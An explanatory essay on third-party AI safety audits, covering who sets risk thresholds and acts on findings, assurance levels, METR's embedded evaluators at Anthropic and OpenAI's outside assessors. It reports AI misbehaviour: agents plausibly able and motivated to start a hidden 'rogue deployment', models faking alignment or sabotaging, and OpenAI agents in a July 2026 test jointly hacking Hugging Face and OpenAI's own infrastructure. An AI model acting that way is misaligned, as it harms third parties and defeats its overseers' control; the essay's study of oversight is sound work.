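# Who Decides in Third-Party AI Safety Audits: Specialist Evaluators and Wider Decision-Makers

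## What a safety audit decides, and who can decide it

A third-party AI safety audit is an examination of a developer's AI systems or safety practices by an outside body, using at least some non-public information. Nonprofit evaluators, private firms and government institutes carry out these audits, mostly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Usage varies. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, counts as third-party evaluation any assessment of a frontier model's capabilities, safety properties or security by an organisation distinct from the developer. A university group testing a public chatbot would qualify under this definition. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition, in which auditors with deep access to non-public material verify the developer's safety and security claims and measure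 its systems and practices against relevant standards.

A safety audit can involve both specialist evaluators and wider decision-makers. Specialist evaluators are people or organisations chosen for their technical skill in testing AI systems or analysing evidence about their risks. Wider decision-makers are bodies chosen for their office, their mandate or whom they represent, such as company boards, agencies, courts or citizens' panels. Any audit system has to divide the work between the two groups, either explicitly or by default.

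### How an audit differs from a company's own tests

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) applies to AI a scheme from other industries that classifies audits by who conducts them. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own product. In a second-party audit, a customer checks a supplier against their contract. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body does the work, usually to standards fixed in advance. A consultant whom the company hires and pays may be called a third-party auditor but still be a doubtful source of outside oversight.

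The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how the developers in this industry body test their own models in two stages. First, internal teams measure whether a model has crossed a dangerous level of capability. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, tests them and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outsiders may join at either stage to check the company's work, test the model by their own methods or lend expertise the company lacks, though lending expertise is closer to extra staffing than to an audit.

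Brundage and colleagues give two reasons why internal testing falls short. Close-knit teams can talk themselves out of their doubts, and the people who judge whether a model is safe work for a company that wants to ship it. As evidence that outside testing helps, they cite the British and American government institutes, whose tests found safety problems that developers fixed before release. Raji and colleagues describe a contrasting case in which findings were not acted on. They say Google dismissed researchers on its AI team and blocked them from publishing critiques of large language models.

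Hiring an outsider does not solve this problem by itself. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) argues that the assurance an assessment can give depends on who controls which systems it covers, what questions the assessor may ask, and how much of the result is made public. A developer that controls all three has hired a testing service rather than an independent auditor.

### Seven decisions about one model

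Suppose a developer wants to release Larch, a model that writes software so well that it might help criminals break into hospital networks. An outside evaluator will audit it. Somebody has to make seven decisions between the first meeting and the last complaint.

| Decision | The question about Larch | What it turns on |
|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | How much help with break-ins is too much? | Mainly values |
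| Scope and access | Which versions, records and staff may the evaluator examine? | Both |
| Findings of fact | What can Larch do, and how often do its safeguards fail? | Technical knowledge |
| Adequacy judgment | Are the safeguards good enough for the threshold? | Both |
| Consequence | Does the release go ahead, wait or change? | Mainly values |
| Publication | Who reads the report, and with what taken out? | Both |
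| Appeal | Who may contest the result, and before whom? | Both |

The risk threshold is the level of risk above which a system should not be developed, used or released. For Larch, it might be that the safeguards fail in at most 2 of every 100 serious attempts to get help with an intrusion. Engineers can judge whether such a rate is measurable, but they cannot derive the 2 from a measurement, because choosing it means deciding how much danger to patients is worth accepting for better software. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the standard process, in which an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before it analyses how likely and how severe the harms are. This order matters because a developer that sets the threshold after seeing the test results can choose one that Larch passes.

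The scope the company offers is three weeks with the public version of Larch. It also runs an unfiltered version for its own engineers, and next month it will let the public version execute code. An evaluator who tests only the version on offer may report on it accurately and still mislead everyone about the company, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. The unfiltered version illustrates what they call portfolio blindness, and the coming change illustrates configuration drift. Working out what access a question requires takes technical knowledge, but how much confidential information a company must disclose to outsiders is a matter of interests and law.

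A finding of fact is a conclusion about what a system can do, what it did or what a company did. For example, Larch completes 12 of 20 practice intrusions with the filters off, and testers get usable help in three of 200 attempts with the filters on. A second team could repeat the tests and dispute the method, but a citizens' panel would have little to add.

Judging adequacy takes more than arithmetic. Three failures in 200 attempts is a rate of 1.5%, which is under the 2% limit. But 200 attempts are a small sample, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 4.3%. Larch passes if the decision rests on the best estimate, but fails if the company has to show that the true rate is below 2%. Statistical methods give the interval, and a specialist can say whether the testers tried hard enough, but neither settles who should bear the burden of proof.

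Deciding what to do with Larch is a further, separate matter. The company could release it, restrict it to vetted customers, hold it back until the filters improve, or release it despite a bad report. Delay also harms people, since hospitals could use Larch to find their own weak points. Someone inside or outside the company has the power to choose. At OpenAI, for instance, the board can have the final say. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' safety policies, quotes a provision that lets the board reverse a management decision and require a different course.

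Publishing the three prompts that got past the filters would help attackers, but leaving out the failure rate would keep hospitals from learning what they most need to know. The usual answer is redaction, which means removing confidential material before a report is published. Brundage and colleagues would give the full text to the company's board and relevant executives, and in some cases to regulators. The public would get a standard summary of the scope, the conclusions and the level of confidence in them. An arbitrator or a standard-setting body would settle disputes over what to redact.

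The company then objects that the 200 attempts were unrealistic, and a hospital association objects that a 2% limit is far too loose. A reviewer equipped to judge the company's factual objection may have no standing to answer the association's, which is about where to set the threshold.

### Facts, analysis and the evidence readers never see

Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood, divides the technical work into fact generation and evidence analysis. Fact generation produces new evidence, as when testers attack Larch's filters. Evidence analysis works out what the available evidence, most of it from the company, implies about risk. Shlegeris suspects that the two require very different skills and doubts that one organisation should do both. He finds it odd that papers on auditing, including *Frontier AI Auditing*, combine them. On this view, outsiders need to generate only a small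 share of the relevant facts in the period of greatest risk. The rest can come from the company, provided that someone independent analyses them.

The distinction is useful, but evidence analysis still contains two of the seven decisions. Estimating how often Larch's filters will fail in real use is a finding of fact, while calling that rate acceptable is an adequacy judgment. Even excellent analysts can slip within a paragraph from the first, where they are experts, to the second, where they have no more expertise than any other citizen.

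Shlegeris also describes assessors who see private evidence and pass on only a conclusion. Shlegeris calls this "evidence-laundering", a working name that isn't meant as a slur and that Shlegeris expects to replace. The term applies when the conclusion rests on facts that the report does not state. It covers "On the basis of private facts, the filters look sound" but not "Testers got past the filters three times in 200", because readers of the second statement know what the claim is, even though they have to trust that nobody is lying. The hidden facts may be the company's secrets or the assessor's own. Shlegeris lists a review by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the assessments that protect company secrets. In the dangerous-capability tests that METR and Britain's AI Security Institute run, the assessor withholds its own material.

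If everything a company shows its auditors must be published, the company will show them less. Giving companies low ratings for disclosing little can also cause problems. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard built on public information, at first rated Google poorly on security because Google had disclosed little, and some people at Google DeepMind then found the scorecard less credible. Private access can give auditors better evidence for a conclusion, but outsiders who see only the conclusion have nothing specific to dispute, which weakens both publication and appeal.

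### How much confidence an audit can give

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers who cannot see the evidence can at least know how thoroughly the auditor checked. Each higher level relies less on the company's word and more on direct checks.

| Level | Length and access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
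| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial access to the workings of key systems, decision records, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked results; practice that departs from policy in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; compromised hardware supply |
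| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that no designer has thought of |

The three weeks with Larch would be an AAL-1 audit. Brundage and colleagues estimate the cost of AAL-1 at roughly $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 at $1 million or more, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 at several million dollars a year, all with very high uncertainty. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 already feasible and expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. One way to reach higher levels is to use embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a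 developer with access to its internal systems.

The levels grade confidence in a conclusion but do not determine who acts on it. The sample conclusions that Brundage and colleagues write for the four levels are all findings of fact: no evidence of reliable help with novel cyberattacks, a release procedure properly followed, no undisclosed training run above an agreed size, and compliance with agreed restrictions. People other than the auditors agree on that size and those restrictions. Auditors recommend fixes, and their work complements regulation but does not replace it. The oversight body that the paper proposes would discipline bad auditors, but it has no stated power to block a model's release. An AAL-4 audit could therefore establish beyond reasonable doubt that Larch breaches its threshold, and the company could still release it unless a law, a contract or its own board prevented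 it.

### Public and private auditors

Governments have often had to decide who should conduct audits. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine audit regimes in *Public vs Private Bodies*, eight American and one European, including those for aircraft certification, medical software, company accounts, radio devices and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. For each, they asked who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

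Public bodies do more of the auditing when the information is sensitive, checking is expensive, the risks are uncertain and outsiders could be seriously harmed. They also do more when a market has few firms, since an agency can then keep up with the number of audits. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges the auditors. Stein and colleagues apply this pattern to AI and recommend that public bodies be directly involved in safety-critical tests that need access to a model's internals. Private auditors under public oversight could handle governance, most security work and tests that only query a model from outside. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff.

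Stein and colleagues describe these regimes but say plainly that they did not measure how well any of them works. They also left enforcement and transparency after the audit out of their main analysis, so the comparison mostly concerns scope, facts and adequacy. The split between public and private bodies also doesn't match the split between specialists and wider decision-makers. At the US Food and Drug Administration, more than 70% of the staff on audit teams are technical specialists. An agency with a public mandate can also employ the experts, in which case the division of labour is within the agency.

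### Gatekeepers, advisers and appeals

A gatekeeper can block something by refusing to approve it, whereas an adviser cannot. Under the practice that the Frontier Model Forum describes, the developer judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so outside assessors are advisers. Their influence then depends heavily on publication, because a company can shelve a private warning about Larch without consequences, while a published one reaches customers, insurers and legislators. Proposals to license private verifiers also raise the question of whether the verifiers would be gatekeepers or advisers, since a licence to inspect need not include the power to block.

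Any gatekeeper will sometimes be wrong, and the losing side will want the ruling reviewed. In a fresh review, the reviewer decides the question again, while in a deferential review, the reviewer overturns the first ruling only for clear error, unreasonableness or unfair procedure. Suppose the evaluator is a gatekeeper and fails Larch because the company has not shown a failure rate below 2%. A fresh reviewer who goes by the best estimate would pass the model. A deferential reviewer would find the evaluator's reading reasonable and leave the ruling alone. Either reviewer would overturn the ruling if the evaluator had miscounted three failures as thirty.

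Fresh review takes substantial resources because the reviewer needs specialists and the same private access that the evaluator had. Without them, a less informed judgment replaces a better informed one. Deferential review takes fewer resources, but it lets whoever decided first choose how to handle doubt. A court or board limited to deferential review formally has the final decision, but it will seldom have much influence on the adequacy judgment.

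Who may appeal an audit decision affects which mistakes come to light. A developer has every reason to contest a decision that wrongly fails a safe system, and none to contest one that wrongly passes an unsafe system. If only developers may appeal, the reviewer hears only about wrongful fails, and an evaluator who dislikes being overturned learns to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues let companies correct factual mistakes in a draft, answer preliminary conclusions and take unresolved disputes to arbitration, but they offer the hospitals in Larch's case no equivalent route. Allowing appeals from people who bear the risk would correct this bias, though it would also add delay and raise hard questions about who counts as affected and how much confidential evidence they may see.

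### Accuracy, accountability and legitimacy

An audit is accurate to the extent that its findings are true and, for a given threshold, its verdicts avoid false passes and false fails. One way to check accuracy is to compare a verdict with what happens afterwards. Another, which Brundage and colleagues suggest for inspecting auditors, is to have a separate auditor repeat the work with equivalent access. Agreement between the two auditors is some evidence of accuracy, though both may miss the same problem. False fails are harder to catch than false passes, because a model that is never released has no record of harmless use.

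*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) tests accountability using three conditions from the political scientist Mark Bovens: a competent body can observe the conduct, require whoever is responsible to justify it, and impose consequences if the justification fails. Rost adds that the body should be independent and have a record of enforcement. Each condition can be checked by asking whether anyone outside the company saw how it chose Larch's filters, whether the company had to answer questions about them, and whether anybody has ever faced consequences for a bad answer. The same questions apply to the auditor.

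Legitimacy concerns the right to decide. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, defines it by whether people subject to a power can recognise it as rightfully exercised, and argues that measured accuracy cannot make up for reasons they cannot follow. Rost offers a similar test for individual cases, which is whether the decision-maker publishes justifications in terms that those subject to its decisions could reasonably accept. Rost considers whether they have a practical way to challenge the decision separately, under freedom from arbitrary power, but that check also belongs in any audit whose burdens fall on outsiders.

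Rost grades existing arrangements as strong, adequate, strained or failing on each of six dimensions, and the same arrangement can score differently on different dimensions. Rost rates the Food and Drug Administration's oversight of AI medical devices as strong on accountability but only adequate on legitimacy. American courts' use of COMPAS, a proprietary program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, rates as strained on both. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the program's use with restrictions, although it could not verify the method behind the scores. The ratings are Rost's own, offered as hypotheses for others to test. An audit of Larch could be similarly uneven. The evaluator might be right about the filters, but the hospitals would learn only that someone they did not choose had found 2% acceptable on their behalf.

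## METR's evaluators inside Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced that six staff of the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) were working inside the company with roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. They could publish their findings without Anthropic's approval. A year earlier, METR was only commenting on Anthropic's reports about itself. METR has gained much more say over what to investigate, how to interpret the evidence and what to tell the public, but no formal say over how much risk Anthropic may take or what the company does after a bad result.

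### From reviewing reports to writing them

METR published its first review of an Anthropic risk report in October 2025. The report concerned the risk of sabotage, in which a model deliberately undermines the people it works for. Anthropic had chosen the question, written the analysis and reached a conclusion. METR read the unredacted text and received non-public evidence from existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. It also drew on its own earlier measurements of the length of software tasks that Claude models could complete. It judged Anthropic's redactions justified on balance. METR (2026) did much the same in March 2026 for the sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6.

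A review in May 2026 was more critical. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. Its evidence included a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) objected that the sample was small, the questions were coarse and the framing was poor, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research well before it automated the work completely. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because METR's own tests, and the lack of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating any key field, supported it.

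Anthropic planned to revise the report in response. METR reviewed both the original and the expected revision, published both reviews and told readers to rely on the first. Publishing both matters because a company that can correct its report before anyone sees the criticism will look better than it should. But Anthropic had relied on internal test suites and monitoring that it did not publish, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not examine whether withholding them was appropriate.

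METR set its own question for the first time in a large assessment covering several companies. In late 2025, METR (2025) announced a plan for regular assessments of the whole frontier industry and said each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. The result was the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot covering February 16 to March 16 at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR studied the danger from AI agents that these companies used internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. METR also received non-public information, such as how the companies used the models.

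METR organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. Its main conclusion, given in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge. METR first wrote a private report for each company. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reposts METR's announcement, the companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control. METR added that, except where it noted otherwise, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions. The exercise still depended on the companies' consent, and METR's law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), describes negotiating the agreements behind it.

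Two more stages followed in the second half of 2026: a study of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research and the agreement to embed six staff.

| Stage | Who chose the question | Who saw the evidence | Who reached the verdict | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, from October 2025 | Anthropic, by writing the report | Anthropic; METR saw private versions or other non-public material | Anthropic, with a second opinion from METR | Anthropic for its report, METR for its review, subject to confidentiality |
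| Frontier Risk Report, February to March 2026 | METR | METR, within the access each company gave | METR | METR, but companies approved the release of their non-public evidence |
| Study of research acceleration, August to October 2026 | Anthropic started the process; METR focused on a few key questions | METR, with limits on systems and unreleased models | METR | METR, but Anthropic could redact anything non-public |
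| Embedded team, announced October 15, 2026 | METR, on risks, incidents and practices | Six METR staff, with some categories off limits | METR | METR, but Anthropic can require redactions in set categories |

### How much AI is accelerating Anthropic's research

METR published the acceleration study on November 5, three weeks after the embedding agreement. The work began well before the embedding arrangement and is separate from it, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, also includes an October 20 review of the part of Anthropic's August risk report that covers misalignment. No entry up to November 5 is described as the embedded team's work. The acceleration study is therefore evidence of what METR can do with deep access,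 but it does not test the October publication terms.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether Anthropic is improving its models faster than before, and how much of any speedup is due to AI. Faster progress leaves less time to find and fix the dangers of each new model. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the question from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, the units used to measure model use, and METR used most of them for data analysis.

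The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that progress had sped up by a factor of about two, but said it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR had scores for three unreleased models whose training ended between July and October. Anthropic had estimated the acceleration at 1.7 in its technical document for Haiku 5.5, a released model. METR's estimate was higher because it included the newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). An outsider with access only to public models would have missed part of the change.

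The estimate also depends on the method, and other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. The index covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement in messier work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more remarkable than it is.

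METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup, mainly by assisting human researchers. If the contributions simply add together, Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, instead of 2 times. In informal polls, employees put their own productivity gain from the best internal model at about 12 times. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a gain in one person's productivity is not the same as a gain in the company's. It saw no shortage of ideas, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this conclusion because it had changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times during the study.

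Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. The redactions are a more serious limit for readers, because Anthropic could remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

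Readers can understand the 1.9 figure and argue with the method behind it, but they can do much less with the conclusion about bottlenecks, because Anthropic redacted the analysis, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That conclusion comes close to what Buck Shlegeris calls evidence-laundering, although METR was open about the missing facts and said the public had to trust its judgment more than it would like.

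### The terms of October 15

Anthropic announced the embedding agreement in a post called *An update on independent evaluators*. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV, describes the main terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the six as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks.

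Anthropic is creating three tiers of outside evaluator.

| Tier | Named evaluator | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | None | More information | Without approval, subject to redactions that the evaluator may dispute in public |
| Third | METR | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

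SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic may later give it more access and more freedom to publish. Anthropic is also arranging for Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, to test its models. So METR's freedom to publish is the exception among the evaluators Anthropic has named.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* lists Anthropic's four requirements for this kind of oversight. Evaluators need enough expertise to recognise when a test has misled them, for instance because a model pretended to be aligned. They must hold no shares in the company and not depend on it for money or operations. They need access that extends to training and safeguards, and they must be free to publish. The METR team works under binding confidentiality agreements, and even METR researchers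 who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. This protects secrets but leaves fewer colleagues who can catch the team's mistakes.

The grounds for redaction matter more than any other term, and public accounts of them differ. Clubic describes narrow categories fixed in advance. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists customer data, privileged information and architecture among them. But NDTV and Clubic say the team generally does not see these three kinds of material, so they would rarely need to be redacted. Anthropic says it will usually share architecture details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Its stated reasons for secrecy are broader than the listed categories. It wants to keep useful information from malicious actors and to protect trade secrets, including details of training and compute. If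 those reasons are also grounds for redaction, Anthropic could redact much of the evidence on how fast and how safely it is working.

The negotiations were contentious, and on October 5 Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published, according to two people quoted in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, another Reuters story, carried by The Indian Express. By October 8, Anthropic had apparently become more flexible with some evaluators. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. The companies feared that embedded staff might take secrets to rivals. One measure under discussion was to have a developer's employees watch the evaluators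 work, which would make it hard for a worried employee to speak to them freely.

On October 14, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR published its own proposal for informing the public about the risks of losing control of AI. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The October terms meet some of these requests by allowing METR to disclose the scope of its work, the limits on its access and its disagreements over redactions. The published accounts of the terms do not mention a guarantee of private interviews or a deadline for Anthropic to finish its redactions. A long delay could do as much damage as a redaction, because a warning about a model is most useful before the model is released.

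### A dispute over one number

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of 2. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

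Suppose the embedded team, working under the October terms, wants to publish the 1.97 and two training figures behind it. The announced terms cover only Anthropic's right to require a redaction and METR's right to object, so the rest of this example is hypothetical.

1. The team sends Anthropic a draft. Anthropic marks all three numbers and cites a category for trade secrets about training.
2. The team agrees that the two training figures belong in that category. It disputes the 1.97, which shows how fast Anthropic is moving but not how it does so. Anthropic answers that a rival could use the 1.97 to work out the other figures.
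3. The two sides look for other wording. "Just under two" might satisfy both.
4. If they cannot agree, Anthropic requires the redaction and the number comes out. METR may not print it in protest.
5. METR publishes the rest with a note. The note explains that a figure for the rate of acceleration is missing, that a conclusion depends on it and that METR considers the redaction unjustified.
6. Anthropic may defend its decision. Nobody rules on whether the 1.97 really belonged in the category.

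Public objection has some force. A company that says it welcomes scrutiny is hurt when its chosen evaluator accuses it of hiding something, especially if it is about to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic was that autumn. The threat of an objection may settle many disputes at the third step, without delay or lawyers. Readers who learn that a conclusion depends on hidden evidence can also give it less weight.

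The November study gives some idea of how well publicity works. METR announced at the top of its report that Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence, and newspapers repeated this. McCandlish then said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said he still thought the decision was right. Publicity therefore led to an explanation but not to the release of the evidence. METR also found some of the redactions hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect, and in such cases the public learns very little from an objection.

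Readers cannot judge the objection either, because they have not seen the number. They have to choose between the evaluator's word and the company's. METR also needs Anthropic's cooperation for its next assessment, and each public complaint could put that at risk. Readers may stop paying attention if METR complains often, but they may take its silence for agreement if it rarely does.

An arbitrator, such as the one Brundage and colleagues propose for audit reports, could read the passage and decide whether it fits the category. This is a much smaller job than repeating the audit, but it would require someone with technical knowledge, security clearance from the company and no stake in the result. The company would also have to accept rulings against it. Public objection is a reasonable substitute when the missing detail is minor or METR can describe it well, but it works badly when a major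 conclusion depends on evidence that METR cannot even describe. Disputes are likely to matter most in those cases. An arbitrator would also be of little use if the agreed categories were so wide that nearly every redaction complied with them.

### What Anthropic must do after a bad finding

If METR concludes that a new Claude model poses an unacceptable risk, Anthropic cannot veto the publication of that finding. But no term that NDTV or Clubic reports obliges the company to delay, restrict or retrain the model, or even to reply. METR is an adviser with unusually good access, and it cannot stop a training run or a release. Those decisions stay with Anthropic's management, under the board and the trust that helps choose the board.

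On November 5, METR published a second document, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The review agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for research acceleration. It also said that the public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who had read the study and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing risk as its models improve, went further. Cotra, quoted by Mowshowitz, thought Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

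McCandlish responded that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including its compliance with the policy, along with new safety and security measures. Anthropic had written the threshold and would also decide whether it had crossed that threshold and what to do next. METR's finding made it harder for Anthropic to stay silent, and the earlier May review had led the company to plan changes to a report, but neither is known to have changed a release.

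### Objections and replies

Six people may be too few. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that they will spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic cites the resident examiners at large banks as a model, but those examiners have bigger teams, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Krell still prefers the arrangement to none, and proposes adding evaluators as the models become more capable.

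METR's record suggests that small teams can find important things when they choose a narrow question. One staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. The acceleration study needed fewer than three full-time people. But a team that finds three problems in the part of the company it examined has learned little about the rest, so a report from six people that found no problems would be much weaker evidence than one that found some. Lack of money need not keep the team small, since METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

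Anthropic also chooses its own evaluators and decides which of them may publish freely. Critics cited in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* compare private AI evaluators to accounting firms with conflicts of interest, and want states to regulate instead. An important difference between METR and an accounting firm is that donors fund METR and its clients do not pay it. Its policy is to disclose any conflict of interest it cannot remove, and it has also shown that it will criticise Anthropic in public.

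Yet METR depends on developers for access to their internal evidence. Even without paying evaluators, companies could favour those who give them less trouble. In the personal essay *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) suggests that evaluators publish their evidence and methods. Outside scientists could then see which evaluators investigate well, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. Readers should have to trust only that the evaluator is not lying, not that it judged every hard scientific question correctly. Redactions kept the November study from meeting this standard.

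Finally, the arrangement is voluntary. Experts told Reuters that without agreed standards and legislation, developers could dictate how outsiders examine them. Anthropic can refuse to renew an agreement or give METR less access under the next one. METR could tell the public, but it would lose access to later models.

Cotra's essay gives a reason not to fix the rules too soon. Scientists have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and developers' safety claims are often too vague to verify. Cotra wants outside investigators to produce much more evidence first, so that companies and governments can then agree on standards and enforce them. This is a good argument against writing today's tests into law, but a weaker one against a legal right of access, since investigators need access to produce the evidence, whatever the standards turn out to be.

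## OpenAI's four outside assessors

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced agreements for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to examine parts of its safety work from inside the company. In its post, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI sets each assessor a separate question, and each has its own agreement about which models, records and staff it may consult. The assessors reach their own findings of fact within those limits. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says the programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord, in which it accepted independent assessments of its safety controls.

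OpenAI had also given outside assessors access that summer. Their investigation of a serious incident is the best evidence so far of what specialists can establish in a few days at a developer and what they are likely to miss.

### Six days on the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test worked together to hack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI brought in three investigators: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes their methods and terms in unusual detail.

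The two sides agreed on seven questions on July 29. Six resembled questions that METR had already published for inquiries of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI also set the period to be investigated, June 26 to July 13, although its agents compromised its own infrastructure after that. The agreement limited the investigators to finding facts about this one episode. It left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether the planned fixes were any good.

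The original plan gave the investigators two days on site. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts of agents at work, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators questioned how it had built the dataset, and OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August and two more in the middle of the month. By the last visit they had about 1,300 transcripts. To check that the set was nearly complete, they took 100 random messages between agents and looked for the action behind each. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. They revised the report heavily after each return visit, so the report would have been worse if a company had held them to the two days it had promised.

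They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not query the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it, and OpenAI's own researchers had no access either.

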